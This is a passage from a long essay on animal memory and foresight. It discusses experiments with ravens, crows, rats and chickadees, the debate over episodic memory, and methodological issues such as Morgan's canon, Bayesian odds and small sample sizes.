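The point about the delay weakens the argument from first trials. Four of the five ravens succeeded in their very first task, before they had experienced the wait. But they had little reason to think the box would come back, since they had just watched someone take it away. A raven that chose the stone because it had become valuable would not have needed to expect the box. By later trials the ravens had good grounds to expect it, but the trials that gave them those grounds had also rewarded them for choosing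 the stone, which could also have trained them to choose it.

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf also thought simpler explanations could account for the ravens' choices. According to Scientific American, Taylor and Redshaw were concerned that the birds had learned to link the tool with food, and were interested in what the birds would do if they saw the reward box destroyed. The ravens should then stop taking the stone if they had been taking it to open the box, but not if they simply valued it.

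Taylor also wanted a control that researchers had already used with apes. Gizmodo Australia reports that apes that already had a tool chose food when offered a second choice. If they had wanted the tool for its own sake, they should have taken another. The ravens' token version could not test this, because each additional token was worth extra food.

The biologist Valerie Dufour, quoted in PBS's *Cunning ravens can plan ahead, study shows*, praised the ravens' ability to anticipate but wished the researchers had tested the 17-hour wait before the 15-minute one. By the time the ravens faced the long wait, they might simply have been very familiar with the task.

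*Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018) rejects the claim that ravens do not plan. Its main evidence against an explanation based on the object's value alone is that the delay affected the birds' choices. If a stone or token had a fixed value, the birds should have chosen it over food equally often with or without a wait. Von Bayern, another researcher quoted by PBS, found the effect of the delay convincing evidence that the birds were sensitive to time and chose the objects for their future value.

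The comparison is evidence against a fixed value, but not against the learned value that Hoerl and McCormack propose, which is lower when the reward comes late. The birds could not have learned the difference during the last test, since every bird chose correctly on every trial. But in training they had always used the objects straight away, with the box or the person present, and they had since experienced the 15-minute wait many times. In the last test, they walked past the box or the person just before choosing, which could have restored the higher value. By then, the birds had also received more rewards for choosing the token than before any earlier test.

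An experimenter could separate these possibilities by letting the birds walk past the box before every choice and varying only the wait. A new signal, such as a coloured card, would indicate the length of the wait. If the birds had learned what the cards meant in another task, their first choices would show whether they could apply that knowledge to the tool. To prevent learning during the test, Lind recommends not rewarding correct choices.

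The apes' results can also be compared with children's. Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014), in *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*, conclude that some great apes, but not all, show mental time travel when held to the same criteria as preschool children. But preschool children may also pass by choosing whatever has become valuable. Boeckle and colleagues describe a study in which children saw a problem and then chose between two objects that had both acquired a high value, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at random, although they remembered which problem they had seen. Passing an easier test is therefore weak evidence of foresight in children that young, as it is in apes.

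### Crows with three tools

Boeckle and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a similar choice. The team included Taylor and Suddendorf as well as Clayton, whose jay experiments supported planning, and they preregistered the design. The crows learned to use a stick to get meat out of a tube, a stone to open a box with a collapsing platform, and a hook-shaped tool to operate a food dispenser. Every tool had therefore led to food, but each worked with only one apparatus.

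The crows then learned the order of events, using only the tube. A crow saw the tube with food inside for one minute and moved to the compartment next door. Five minutes later, it could choose one item from a tray holding the three tools, a ball and a piece of food. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the tube. In some trials the tube held meat and the tray held apple, which crows like less, so the best choice was the stick. In others the foods were swapped, so the best choice was the meat. After this training, the crows had a reason to expect the apparatus, unlike the ravens on their first trials.

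Four of the nine crows that began training reached the final test, which alternated between the other two pieces of apparatus. A crow that had seen the platform box needed the stone, and one that had seen the dispenser needed the hook. The stick had brought the most food in the latest training, so a crow that chose by value alone should have taken it every time.

| Crow | Correct choices out of 10 (chance is 2) |
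|---|---|
| Neptune | 9 |
| Triton | 7 |
| Uranus | 7 |
| Saturn | 3 |

The crows showed no sign of improving during the test, which makes it less likely that they learned the right choices from the rewards they received in it. However, there were only 40 trials in all, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement. The crows never chose the ball or the apple, perhaps because training had taught them to ignore both. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis as if there had been only three options, and the same three birds still scored above chance.

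This is better evidence than the raven experiment, because one fixed value for each tool cannot explain why a crow took the stone after seeing one apparatus and the hook after seeing another. Learning could still explain these choices if each tool's value depended on which apparatus the crow had seen. The task resembles delayed matching in pigeons, with the apparatus as the sample and the tools as the choices. The platform box might make the crow think of the stone, and the crow might keep the stone in mind for five minutes and take it when the tray appeared, without thinking about going back to the box. Lind's equations would allow this if the situation S included a memory of the apparatus.

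Boeckle and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule out associative learning, though they think it unlikely because of the delays and because the right tool in one trial was wrong in the next. They suggest letting the crow see someone remove or destroy the apparatus before it chooses. A crow only holding "stone" in mind should still take the stone, while one preparing to open the box should take the apple. For this test, the researchers would need a food that the crows had not learned to ignore.

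### A tool that has never brought food

The crows had already used all three tools to get food many times. A test would better separate planning from learned value if the animal had never gained anything from the tool and could work out its use only by remembering a single event.

Suppose some crows have often handled a ring, a block and a peg without reward. From earlier training with other objects, they know that a box they see in the afternoon will be available the next morning. One afternoon, each crow watches a person use the three objects to open three new boxes, a different object for each box, and leave the same amount of meat in each. The person closes the boxes, then destroys two of them in front of the crow. An hour later, in another room, the crow can take one of the three objects. If the remaining box is the one the block opens, the crow should take the block.

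In Lind's model, the block would have no advantage over the ring or the peg, because taking it has never led the crow to anything of value. One success would not be enough even if the crow had opened the box itself. In the worked example, the value of taking the tool fell after the first trial because the apparatus had no value when the animal reached it, and a faster learning rate would have made it fall further. Other associative models keep a trace of recent events and could link the block with meat after one demonstration. But they should link the ring and the peg with meat just as strongly, since the person used each once.

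Only each crow's first choice would count, because after a success the crow would have been rewarded for taking the block. A crow that guessed would be right a third of the time, so the experiment would need more birds than most studies of tool saving have had. With 12 crows, for example, at least eight would have to choose correctly to do clearly better than guessing. The experimenters would also have to vary which box remained, in case the crows simply preferred blocks.

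If the crows passed, learned value would be a poor explanation, but temporal updating could still explain the result. As Hoerl and McCormack suggest for the ravens, the crows might only have beliefs about where the meat is and what opens the box. They would need the demonstration to form those beliefs, but they would not have to think back to it or ahead to the next morning.

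## Conscious recollection and evidence from the brain

Suppose one of the crows in that imagined experiment did think back to the demonstration. Some researchers would still not credit it with episodic memory, because on Tulving's later definition, remembering an event involves re-experiencing it. Boyle and Brown set out the reasoning as a short argument:

1. Having episodic memory requires conscious recollection.
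2. Nobody can demonstrate conscious recollection in animals.
3. Therefore, nobody can demonstrate episodic memory in animals.

If both premises are true, a jay could pass every test described so far and the question would still be open. Anyone who disputes this has to reject one of the premises.

### What autonoesis is supposed to be

Boyle and Brown question the first premise. They argue that Tulving gave conflicting accounts of autonoesis, his term for conscious recollection, and offered little evidence that episodic memory requires it. Researchers who still include autonoesis in the definition of episodic memory also disagree about what it is.

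On one account, autonoesis is a feeling of reliving an event. Redshaw (2024), in *The recursive grammar of mental time travel*, describes it instead as conscious awareness that the experience one is representing belongs to the past or future. Someone who knows they are thinking about last summer but can barely picture it might have this awareness without much feeling of reliving. Redshaw also considers whether autonoesis requires understanding that one's present mind is representing one's past or future mind. He leaves this open, but notes that if it were true, we might be less inclined to attribute autonoesis to animals. A rat with a vivid image of a maze might have autonoesis in the first sense, but it would need some idea of its own mind to have it in this more demanding sense.

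Evidence from people with aphantasia, who cannot form visual images, suggests that the feeling of reliving an event is partly separate from memory for it. They have some difficulty describing past events in rich detail. But according to *Measuring episodic memory and mental time travel* (Collaro, Barton and colleagues, 2024), imagery is less closely tied to the accuracy of a memory than to the quality of the experience of remembering. This doesn't show that people can remember an event without any conscious recollection, since those with aphantasia may relive it in other ways, such as through sounds.

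Tulving claimed in his 1983 book that episodic memory is unique to humans. *A short natural history of mental time travels* reports the explanation he gave two decades later. When he wrote the book, behaviourism, which avoided talk of inner experience, was still restraining memory research, and he wanted to stress that there was more to human memory. His explanation isn't evidence that animals lack episodic memory.

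In *A Definition Stuck in the Past*, Madan (2026) proposes removing experience from the definition of episodic memory. The term would then mean a testable representation of what happened in an episode, where and when. Conscious recollection would be a separate component, useful as further evidence in humans but not required for claims about other species. Much of what researchers now call episodic-like memory would count as episodic memory.

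The proposal would make the first premise false, but only by changing what "episodic memory" means. Whether an animal relives an old injury would still matter morally, and researchers would need another name for that question. The new definition also has to exclude some knowledge of one's own life. For example, a person may know what happened in a childhood accident, and where and when, only because relatives have told them.

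### Looking for recollection in parts

The second premise is also open to doubt. Boyle argued in 2020 that the experience of recollection has several components, and that researchers can look for each one separately. For example, someone who relives an event represents how things were arranged and the order in which the parts of the event happened. Researchers can test whether an animal's memory has these features, much as they look for several signs of pain in animals that can't report it.

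Experiments on people can show which tests are most likely to involve recollection. Collaro and colleagues describe a task that Eacott and Norman devised for rats. A rat explores a plain arena with one object on the left and another on the right. It then explores the arena with patterned walls and floor, where the objects have swapped places. Finally, it returns to the plain arena, which now has a copy of the first object on each side. Rats prefer to explore what is new, and they spend more time with the copy on the right, where they had never seen that object in the plain arena. To do this, they must remember which object was where in which setting.

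Easton and colleagues gave people a similar task. The participants looked at nine objects on a screen for 30 seconds, then saw the same objects in different positions on another background. When asked which background had gone with an object in a particular position, they did better than chance only if they said they remembered seeing it there. In another version, both backgrounds were plain and participants had to say whether the arrangement had come first or second. This time they also did better than chance when they said they just knew the answer. They may have judged which memory seemed weaker and assumed it was older.

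The rats' task is therefore better evidence of recollection than a test that an animal could pass by judging how long ago something happened. But a "remember" answer in such studies means that the person can retrieve some detail of the original occasion. The results link the task to retrieving such details, but they don't show whether a rat feels anything when it does so. A rat might also solve the task using a method that people don't.

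A sceptic might reply that no set of components could rule out the possibility that an animal behaves as if it recollects but experiences nothing. Boyle and Brown answer that the same is true of other people, yet we do not conclude that a science of human minds is impossible. If "demonstrate" means "find strong evidence", the second premise is much less secure.

They also describe how Eichenbaum and colleagues reversed the argument in 2005. If episodic memory always involves conscious recollection, then any evidence that an animal has episodic memory is also evidence that it consciously recollects. This is correct, but the evidence may be weak. People can answer the question about order without recollecting anything, so an animal's correct answer to a similar question should raise our confidence only a little.

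### A different kind of memory

Some researchers accept that animals remember events but think these memories differ in kind from human ones. Keven holds that animals' event memories are like snapshots and, unlike human episodic memories, do not form a story. Mahr and Csibra argue that animals' event memories lack the "feelings of remembering" that accompany human ones.

One reply is that human memories do not always have these features. Someone who remembers only a flash of headlights from a car crash has no story to tell, but most psychologists would probably still call the memory episodic. Another reply is that some animals seem to represent order, as the rats did with lists of odours. Keven could answer that knowing the order of four odours is much less than understanding how one event led to another.

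Even if animal and human memories differ, they might still be forms of the same thing. Boyle and Brown compare memory with hearts, which have two chambers in fish, three in amphibians and reptiles, and four in birds and mammals, but are all still hearts. Boyle and Brown call the question of which differences matter the Problem of Interspecific Variation.

Similar traits can also have different origins. *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory* gives the example of monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look almost identical but belong to different species because different developmental processes produce their appearance. The same could be true of human and animal memory. But the article also argues that even episodic and semantic memory in humans do not have separate mechanisms, and that one shades into the other. Memories of many similar holiday dinners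 can merge into a general memory that still feels partly like reliving one of them. If there is no sharp boundary in people, it is unreasonable to insist that an animal's memory must be one or the other.

### Classifying memory by what it does

People recognise a fish's heart as a heart largely because it pumps blood. In *How do we know if animals remember?* (2025), Boyle and Brown apply this idea to memory. They propose that an animal has episodic memory if it has a memory system with the same proximal functions as human episodic memory. A system's proximal functions are the most basic effects for which natural selection favoured it, and its distal functions are the further benefits that follow. Pumping blood would be a proximal function of the heart, and helping the animal escape predators would be a distal one.

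The distinction between a trait's basic job and its distal functions weakens a common argument against episodic memory in animals. Suddendorf and others think that episodic memory evolved because it helps people plan, and they doubt that animals have it partly because they doubt that animals can plan. But planning is a distal function, and a trait can bring different benefits in different species. Electric eels use electric discharges to stun prey, while some other fish use them only to sense and communicate. A jay's memory might likewise do the same basic job as a person's but support food storing and little else.

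The approach depends on identifying the basic job correctly. Many species may qualify if that job is just to store information about a single event for later retrieval, but fewer will if it also includes marking the event as past. Using evolution to decide between these definitions risks circular reasoning, because researchers would need to know which ancestors had episodic memory, and working that out requires knowing which animals have it now. Boyle and Brown themselves raised this problem in their earlier paper. Researchers could make progress by examining what the memory system does while an animal is using it.

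### Replay in the hippocampus

Every vertebrate has a brain structure that corresponds to the human hippocampus, inherited from an ancestor that lived about 500 million years ago. Having this structure is alone only weak evidence of episodic memory, because the hippocampus also helps animals navigate. It contains place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular location. As a rat runs along a track, the cells for successive places fire in turn, so a researcher who knows each cell's place can read the rat's route from its brain activity.

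When the rat later rests or sleeps, the same cells may fire in the same order, about ten times faster. This hippocampal replay, which is different from the behavioural replay of odour lists, typically happens during brief bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples.

Corballis and Suddendorf had argued for years that only humans are capable of mental time travel, but evidence of replay persuaded Corballis that he had been wrong. He describes several of the findings in Corballis (2013), *Wandering tales*. In one experiment, rats ran back and forth along a track. Their place cells fired in the order of the coming run before each run, and in reverse order afterwards. In another, rats learned which of 36 locations contained a reward. Before they set off from a random location, their place cells traced a route to the reward, even if they had never taken that route. In other recordings, place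 cells traced paths through parts of a maze that the rats had not visited.

Corballis took these findings as evidence that rats can imagine past and future journeys. He dismissed the objection that replay is too fast for this, since he could imagine his hour-long walk to work in less than a minute. But he thought human mental time travel was far more complex, because people also remember who was there, what they did and how it felt. At the time he did not know whether replay could represent anything except location. *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences* reports that the order in which a rat's cells fired during replay reflected its path, while their firing rate reflected which of three tasks it was doing.

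Suddendorf was not persuaded, and Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence* quotes him as saying there are "few signs" that animals act with the flexible foresight characteristic of humans. People can imagine almost any event and judge how likely and desirable it is, whereas jays plan, if they plan at all, mainly when storing food. The two positions are more compatible than they look, because Corballis's evidence is about a mechanism that humans share with rats, while Suddendorf's reply is about how much humans can do with it. Rats could have the mechanism and use it for little more than choosing routes.

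Logan (2014) points out in *Making progress in non-human mental time travel* that there was no direct evidence that replayed place-cell sequences involve imagining or planning. She suggests showing a resting rat a picture of the feeder that holds its favourite food, and recording activity in the rest of its brain while checking whether its place cells replay the route there. If the feeder refilled only after a delay, the rat's replay might also show whether it took the delay into account.

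Replay is even weaker evidence of memory for particular events. A rat may have run the same route a hundred times, and researchers can't tell from a sequence of places which run, if any, its brain is replaying. A sequence along a path the rat never took can't be a memory of any run. Both kinds of sequence could come from a general map of the maze, which is closer to semantic memory.

### Barcodes in chickadees

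Chickadees are small birds that hide thousands of seeds. Each time a bird hides one, it has to form a new memory, at a moment researchers can identify. In *Barcoding of episodic memories in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird*, Chettih, Mackevicius and colleagues (2024) recorded from the hippocampus of black-capped chickadees as they moved around an arena 76 cm square. The floor had 128 holes, each covered by a rubber flap, where the birds could hide sunflower seeds. In a typical session, a bird hid about a hundred seeds.

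Chettih and colleagues compared four kinds of event: hiding a seed, retrieving one, checking a site by lifting the flap without adding or removing anything, and just landing at a site. Place cells behaved much as in rats, with similar activity at neighbouring sites. But when a bird hid a seed, most of the excitatory neurons, which stimulate other cells, went quiet, while a few fired in unusually strong bursts. Different sites had different patterns of firing, and these were unrelated even when the sites were only 5 cm apart. The researchers call these patterns barcodes.

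To isolate the barcode, the researchers estimated the place-cell activity at each site from the activity at other sites and subtracted that estimate. They then measured how closely the activity during later or earlier events resembled the barcode. A score of 1 equals the similarity in overall activity between two ordinary visits to the same site.

| Event | At the site where the bird hid the seed | At a neighbouring site |
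|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a seed | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Checking the site | 1.6 | 0.17 |
| Visiting without lifting the flap | 0.55 | 0.07 |

The barcode therefore came back strongly when the bird retrieved a seed, and much less when it only landed at the site. But hiding and retrieving a seed involve similar movements, so the barcode might simply stand for "handling a seed at this site". It would then be the same every time the bird handled a seed there.

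But birds often hid several seeds at the same site during a session, and the barcode differed each time. Barcodes from consecutive caches at a site were more alike than barcodes from caches with others there in between. Time alone did not explain this, because after the first few minutes, the similarity between consecutive barcodes stayed about the same however much time separated them. When a bird retrieved a seed, its brain activity was most like the barcode from the last time it had hidden one there, even if that was 45 minutes earlier. The barcode seemed to identify a particular act of hiding, not just a place or a type of action.

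This is closer to memory for a single event than any finding about replay. The hippocampus also contained cells that responded to whether a site held a seed. When a bird hid a seed, the place, barcode and seed signals all occurred within about a second, and Chettih and colleagues suggest the barcode might link the place and seed signals. In another experiment, on a circular track, hiding seeds did not detectably change the birds' place cells. The researchers think place cells may represent lasting features of the surroundings while barcodes represent events there. This distinction resembles the one between semantic and episodic memory.

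An updating account could still accommodate much of this. A computer may give every new file a unique number to keep files from getting mixed up, and that number need not record anything about the day someone saved the file. A barcode might similarly help a bird store "seed at this site" without confusing it with a hundred similar entries. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* describes a simulated network in which barcodes serve as this kind of index.

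The updating account also predicts that a bird keeps no record of a seed it has taken. After a bird took a seed, its checks of the site stopped reactivating the barcode within minutes, sooner than when the seed was still there. This fits the account, but the bird had no reason to retrieve the old memory. A better test would be to reward birds for reporting where they had hidden a seed that was now gone, and see whether that seed's barcode returned.

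### When the bird remembers

The barcode reappeared only about a quarter of a second before the bird's beak touched the site. Smulders and Cheng (2025), in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*, conclude that the results fit cued recall better than free recall. The sight of the hiding place may remind the bird of the seed, whereas a person can think of last night's dinner without seeing the plate. Earlier, Smulders, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations*, found that coal tits seemed to rely mainly on a simpler process, recognising how familiar a site looked. But familiarity alone would not explain why the barcode at retrieval matched one act of hiding better than others at the same site.

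The researchers may also have missed earlier reactivations. They averaged across many retrievals, so if the barcode appeared 2 seconds before one and 15 seconds before another, the average might show nothing. The arena was also so small that birds could see every site from anywhere in it. Smulders and Cheng recommend searching each retrieval separately for a barcode that appears when the bird is not looking at the site.

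Even then, the barcode might accompany the memory without helping the bird to find the seed. According to the Zuckerman Institute, where the team works, Chettih wants to know whether activating a barcode would make a bird go to the corresponding site. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence that birds use barcodes to remember. Testing longer delays would also be useful, since the recordings covered only about an hour and chickadees can remember for weeks where they hid food.

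### From brain activity to experience

If activating a barcode did send a bird to the right site, researchers would know that the bird had used a stored record of hiding a seed there, but not whether retrieving the record felt like anything to the bird. People can represent past events without awareness. Redshaw points out that a person may reach the end of a dull page before noticing that their mind has wandered, and suggests that replay in rats could also occur without awareness.

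To infer experience from brain activity, researchers would first have to link the two in humans, who can report what they remember. Studies of amnesic patients already connect recollection with the hippocampus, and Chettih and colleagues cite recordings of human hippocampal neurons that responded to a particular combination of objects but not to the objects separately. A more specific test could use Easton's question about which arrangement came first, since people can answer it correctly with or without recollecting. Researchers could look for brain activity that occurs only when people answer by recollecting, then look for similar activity in chickadees.

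But such activity might reflect the extra details that people retrieve when they recollect an event, not the feeling of reliving it. That feeling might also depend on areas outside the hippocampus. Human episodic memory involves parts of the prefrontal cortex that may exist only in primates, although other areas of a bird's brain may have a similar function. Researchers would then have to decide how similar the activity in a bird's brain must be to count as the same process, which they cannot determine from recordings alone.

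## Choosing between rival explanations of the same behaviour

When several explanations fit an animal's behaviour and brain recordings do not show which is right, many researchers have relied on Morgan's canon, a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. He wrote that nobody should explain an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if a faculty lower "in the psychological scale" could explain it.

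### Morgan's canon and Clever Hans

In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick describes one of Morgan's examples, in which a dog learned to open a latched gate with its nose. The dog could have found the movement by accident and repeated it because the gate opened, even though an onlooker might think it understood the latch.

A German horse called Clever Hans became the standard warning against overlooking rival explanations. In the early 1900s, Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof the right number of times. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse usually failed if the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Questioners were unknowingly making a slight movement when Hans reached the right number, and he stopped tapping when he saw it.

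By following the canon, Pfungst would have looked for a lower explanation than arithmetic, but he would not have known which one to accept. He solved the case by finding situations where arithmetic and cueing would lead to different answers. Ruling out cues also does not establish what an animal understands. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, pointed out that even without cueing, experiments on communication between chimpanzees could fail to show that the animals were communicating their intentions.

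Morgan wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of truth". He thought it was usually simpler to explain an animal's behaviour as we would explain a person's, which is what his canon discourages. In 1903 he added that researchers may appeal to a higher process if they have independent evidence that the animal has it. But psychologists often take the canon to mean that the simplest explanation is the likeliest. Thomas (2019), in *Morgan's Canon*, reports that 18 of 32 textbooks on the history of psychology presented it this way.

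Morgan based the canon on evolution. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace his argument to the assumptions that an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If lower faculties account for everything an animal does, a higher one would have brought its ancestors no advantage, so it probably did not evolve. This reasoning applies only to an animal's behaviour as a whole. Even if a jay can find its worms without recalling anything, recollection could have evolved because it helps with something else.

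In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober argues that probability theory alone does not justify the canon. He discusses beliefs about other minds, but the argument also applies to memory. If every animal that recalls events also knows facts, an animal can't be more likely to do both than to know facts, just as a basket can't be more likely to contain at least two apples than at least one. But the rival hypotheses are that the animal knows facts *only* and that it also recalls events. Probability theory does not favour the first of these, just as it does not make exactly one apple more likely than exactly two. Counting how many species have each kind of memory would help, but researchers can't do that until they know which animals recall events.

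Fitzpatrick separates two ways of using the canon. Some researchers accept the lower explanation whenever the evidence leaves both open, although they could stay neutral. Others only refuse to accept the higher explanation until they have ruled out the lower one. Fitzpatrick objects that even this second use guards only against overestimating animals, when researchers can also underestimate them. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees use dances to tell other bees where food is. Throughout that time, researchers could still hold the lower explanation that the bees followed the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a rule he calls evidentialism, under which researchers accept an explanation, higher or lower, only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives.

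Still, over 70% of the 210 researchers surveyed in *The Hidden Side of Animal Cognition Research* considered the canon useful, though many added qualifications.

### What counts as simple

Even if researchers agreed to prefer simpler explanations, they would still have to decide what makes an explanation simple. One measure is how many things it postulates. Hoerl and McCormack say that any account of the jays needs a certain belief, and that updating adds only a timer to it. Boyle and Brown reply that an updating system has other components too, so it is not clearly simpler in this sense. The count also depends on how much behaviour the explanation has to cover. Updating needs a timer for the jays' worms, labels for the order of the rats' odours, and some reason why animals store details they have never needed, whereas a single memory for events might cover all three.

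The explanations can also be compared by how much computation they require of the animal. A jay with a timer does not have to infer anything when it searches, which favours updating. But a chickadee may hide a hundred seeds in a session, and it would need a hundred timers to track their ages separately. If it stored the time of each event instead, it would need one clock and would have to work out a seed's age only when the age mattered. Which method is less demanding depends on how brains work. If memory traces change with age anyway, the hundred timers might require almost no extra computation.

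Researchers can also prefer explanations that appeal to older or more widespread traits. Simple associative learning is very widespread, but Boyle and Brown note that episodic memory may be old and widespread too. A related approach is to prefer the explanation that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. If people and chimpanzees solve a problem in the same way, they may have inherited one mechanism from a common ancestor, whereas two different mechanisms would require more changes. This reasoning can favour a higher explanation of the chimpanzee's behaviour. It is much less helpful for jays, whose last common ancestor with humans lived over 300 million years ago.

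It isn't clear that knowing a fact is simpler than recalling an event. Boyle and Brown point out that influential accounts of semantic memory tie it to its own form of awareness and to abilities that seem to involve language. So a sceptic who says a jay "just knows" where its worms are may be attributing something quite demanding to the bird.

There is a mathematical reason to prefer one kind of simplicity, which Sober takes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. If a model has *k* adjustable settings, its score is

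log(probability of the data under the best settings) − *k*

Each extra setting therefore has to make the data at least 2.7 times as probable to be worth including. The penalty exists because a model with many settings can fit chance patterns in the old data and then predict new data badly. This measure does not automatically favour lower faculties. For example, the simulated jays of Brea and colleagues learned by simple association, but the researchers adjusted their settings separately for each experiment, and each adjustment would count against the model. The score estimates how well a model will predict, not whether it is true.

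### Why the lean explanation is not a null hypothesis

Some researchers defend a lower explanation by calling it the "null hypothesis", which others must reject before claiming anything more. Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, argue that this label gives the explanation the authority of statistics without the statistical reasoning that would justify it. Their example is the dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what others see or only follow rules about others' behaviour.

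In a well-designed experiment, the null hypothesis is that the result is due to chance variation in things the experimenters tried to control, such as the order of trials. They can use the data to estimate how much variation to expect. In the jay experiment, a null hypothesis might be that the birds choose sides at random. Updating, by contrast, is a claim about what goes on in the bird, and it predicts that the bird will choose correctly. If the experimenters reject the null hypothesis, they still have to decide between updating and remembering.

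Failing to reject a null hypothesis isn't normally evidence that it is true, because the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. Someone who accepts updating by default, as the null hypothesis, goes further than statistics would allow even for a real null hypothesis. Bausman and Halina add that supporters of the lower explanation of chimpanzee behaviour see it as the null, and so have mostly not looked for direct evidence that chimpanzees have the rules it requires.

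### Bennett's thermostat

Bennett proposed a different test for when an observer may explain behaviour by what a creature wants and thinks. His example in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* is a thermostat whose switch closes whenever the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. We could say that the thermostat wants the room to be about 68 degrees and thinks that closing its switch will warm the room. Bennett rejects this explanation as false because the one mechanical rule covers every case that the goal was supposed to explain.

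He thinks an explanation by goals and beliefs is legitimate only if it unites cases that no single mechanical rule covers. His imagined animal, for example, cried in response to many different signs of a predator. Such explanations can give useful predictions even when the predictions are vague, such as that a hungry animal will go after a rabbit somehow. If we found that one simple mechanism linked the position of a fly to the movement of a chameleon's tongue, we would have reason to stop saying that the chameleon thinks its tongue will catch the fly.

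Bennett treats this as a matter of degree, since behaviour may depend on one mechanism, several or thousands. The philosopher Donald Davidson took him to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when scientists discovered how it worked. Bennett answered that it matters whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone has found it.

The rule helps distinguish belief from habit. Morgan's dog may only have a habit of opening one gate in one way. If it also dug under the fence and waited by the door for visitors, a desire to get out would explain all of this behaviour, which the latch habit could not. But the rule does not distinguish remembering from updating, because both explain the dog's behaviour by what it believes.

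### How a result changes the odds

A test can distinguish two explanations only if they give its result different probabilities. The rule for combining a result with earlier evidence is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if A is true ÷ probability of the result if B is true)

Suppose a dog has buried a bone under the hedge. Hypothesis A is that it remembers burying the bone. Hypothesis B is that it only keeps its model of the world up to date. The numbers here are invented. Before any test, A has a probability of 20% and B 80%, so the odds of A to B are 1 to 4.

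In the first test, the dog has to go back to the hedge. In the second, its owner removes the bone in front of the dog and later asks it to show where the bone was. The dog has learned to answer this question about toys but has no reason to expect it about a bone.

| Test | Chance of passing if A is true | Chance of passing if B is true | Odds of A to B after a pass | Probability of A after a pass |
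|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the hedge | 90% | 90% | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Shows where the bone used to be | 60% | 10% | 6 to 4 | 60% |

Passing the first test doesn't change the odds, but passing the second multiplies them by six. If the dog failed the second test, the odds would fall to 1 to 9, and the probability that it remembers burying the bone would be 10%.

A sceptic might fairly reply that the dog could also store, as a fact, where bones used to be, but the sceptic can't move all of B's probability to this new version after seeing the result. Suppose the new version had a probability of 8% beforehand, leaving 72% for plain updating, and also gives the dog a 60% chance of passing. After a pass, the probabilities are 50% for remembering, 30% for plain updating and 20% for the new version. The result still supports remembering, but less strongly than it did without the new version.

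The calculation does not show how to choose the starting probabilities. Two people who agree about what each hypothesis predicts may still disagree after seeing the result because they started with different probabilities. But they should agree about which hypothesis the result favours and how strongly, which they could not learn from a rule that always favours one side.

### Rival explanations or different levels

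The odds calculation assumes that the explanations compete. Buckner, in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, observes that comparative psychology has long accepted a cognitive explanation only after ruling out associative ones. But an associative model might describe how a cognitive process works. We can explain a calculator's answer by its circuits or by the sum it is doing, and both explanations can be true. Boyle and Brown suggest that we could read the simulated jays this way, as showing how a brain might retrieve memories of events.

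The philosopher Mike Dacey goes further and treats "association" as a placeholder for a causal link between mental states, which many mechanisms could produce. In *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, Voudouris (2025) argues that the distinction is a by-product of how psychologists come up with hypotheses.

Particular models can still compete. For example, if real cuttlefish could report on individual meals, the simulated cuttlefish's table of numbers would be wrong as an account of their memory. A model that stored each meal separately and retrieved it by association might explain how they remember. Similarly, Lind's model of tool saving competes with planning if we take it to mean that the animal stores only learned values, but an animal that plans could still learn some of those values in the way Lind describes.

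### Few animals and unpublished failures

Any such comparison depends on reliable results, and experiments on animal memory and foresight are often very small. The key group in the first jay experiment had five birds, each version of the raven experiment had four, and four crows reached the final test with three tools. A close repeat of the jays' breakfast-room experiment, done 14 years later with six birds of another species, did not reproduce the original result.

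One animal can be enough to show that some member of a species can do something. The crow Neptune, for example, chose correctly nine times out of ten, which would almost never happen by guessing. But animals can learn during repeated tests, so researchers often have to rely on first trials, and then the number of animals matters a great deal.

Suppose each animal makes one choice between two options, and animals with the ability being tested choose correctly 75% of the time. Researchers claim success only if the group's chance of scoring that high by guessing is below 5%.

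| Animals | Correct choices needed | Chance of success without the ability | Chance of success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 37% |
| 24 | 17 | 3.2% | 77% |

With eight animals, the experiment would miss a real ability almost two times out of three, so a failure would cut the odds that the animals have the ability by only about a third. With 24 animals, a failure would cut those odds by about three quarters. A success would also be stronger evidence in the larger experiment, multiplying the odds by about 24 instead of 10.

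These figures hold only if researchers publish whatever they find. Researchers surveyed for *The Hidden Side of Animal Cognition Research* reported publishing a median of 80% of their studies, and often gave negative or inconclusive results as the reason for leaving others unpublished. In 39.7% of responses, they said they sometimes hoped for one result over another, and in 38.8% they said they often did. Most believed they could often or always set such hopes aside, though they were more worried about bias in the field as a whole than in their own work.

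Suppose ten laboratories run the experiment with eight animals and publish only successes. The chance that at least one laboratory will publish a success is 30% if the animals lack the ability and 99% if they have it. A reader who learns only that someone has succeeded should therefore multiply the odds that the animals have the ability by about 3, not 10. Registering experiments in advance, as Boeckle and colleagues did with their crows, helps readers find out about the failures.

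### When a mistake would be costly

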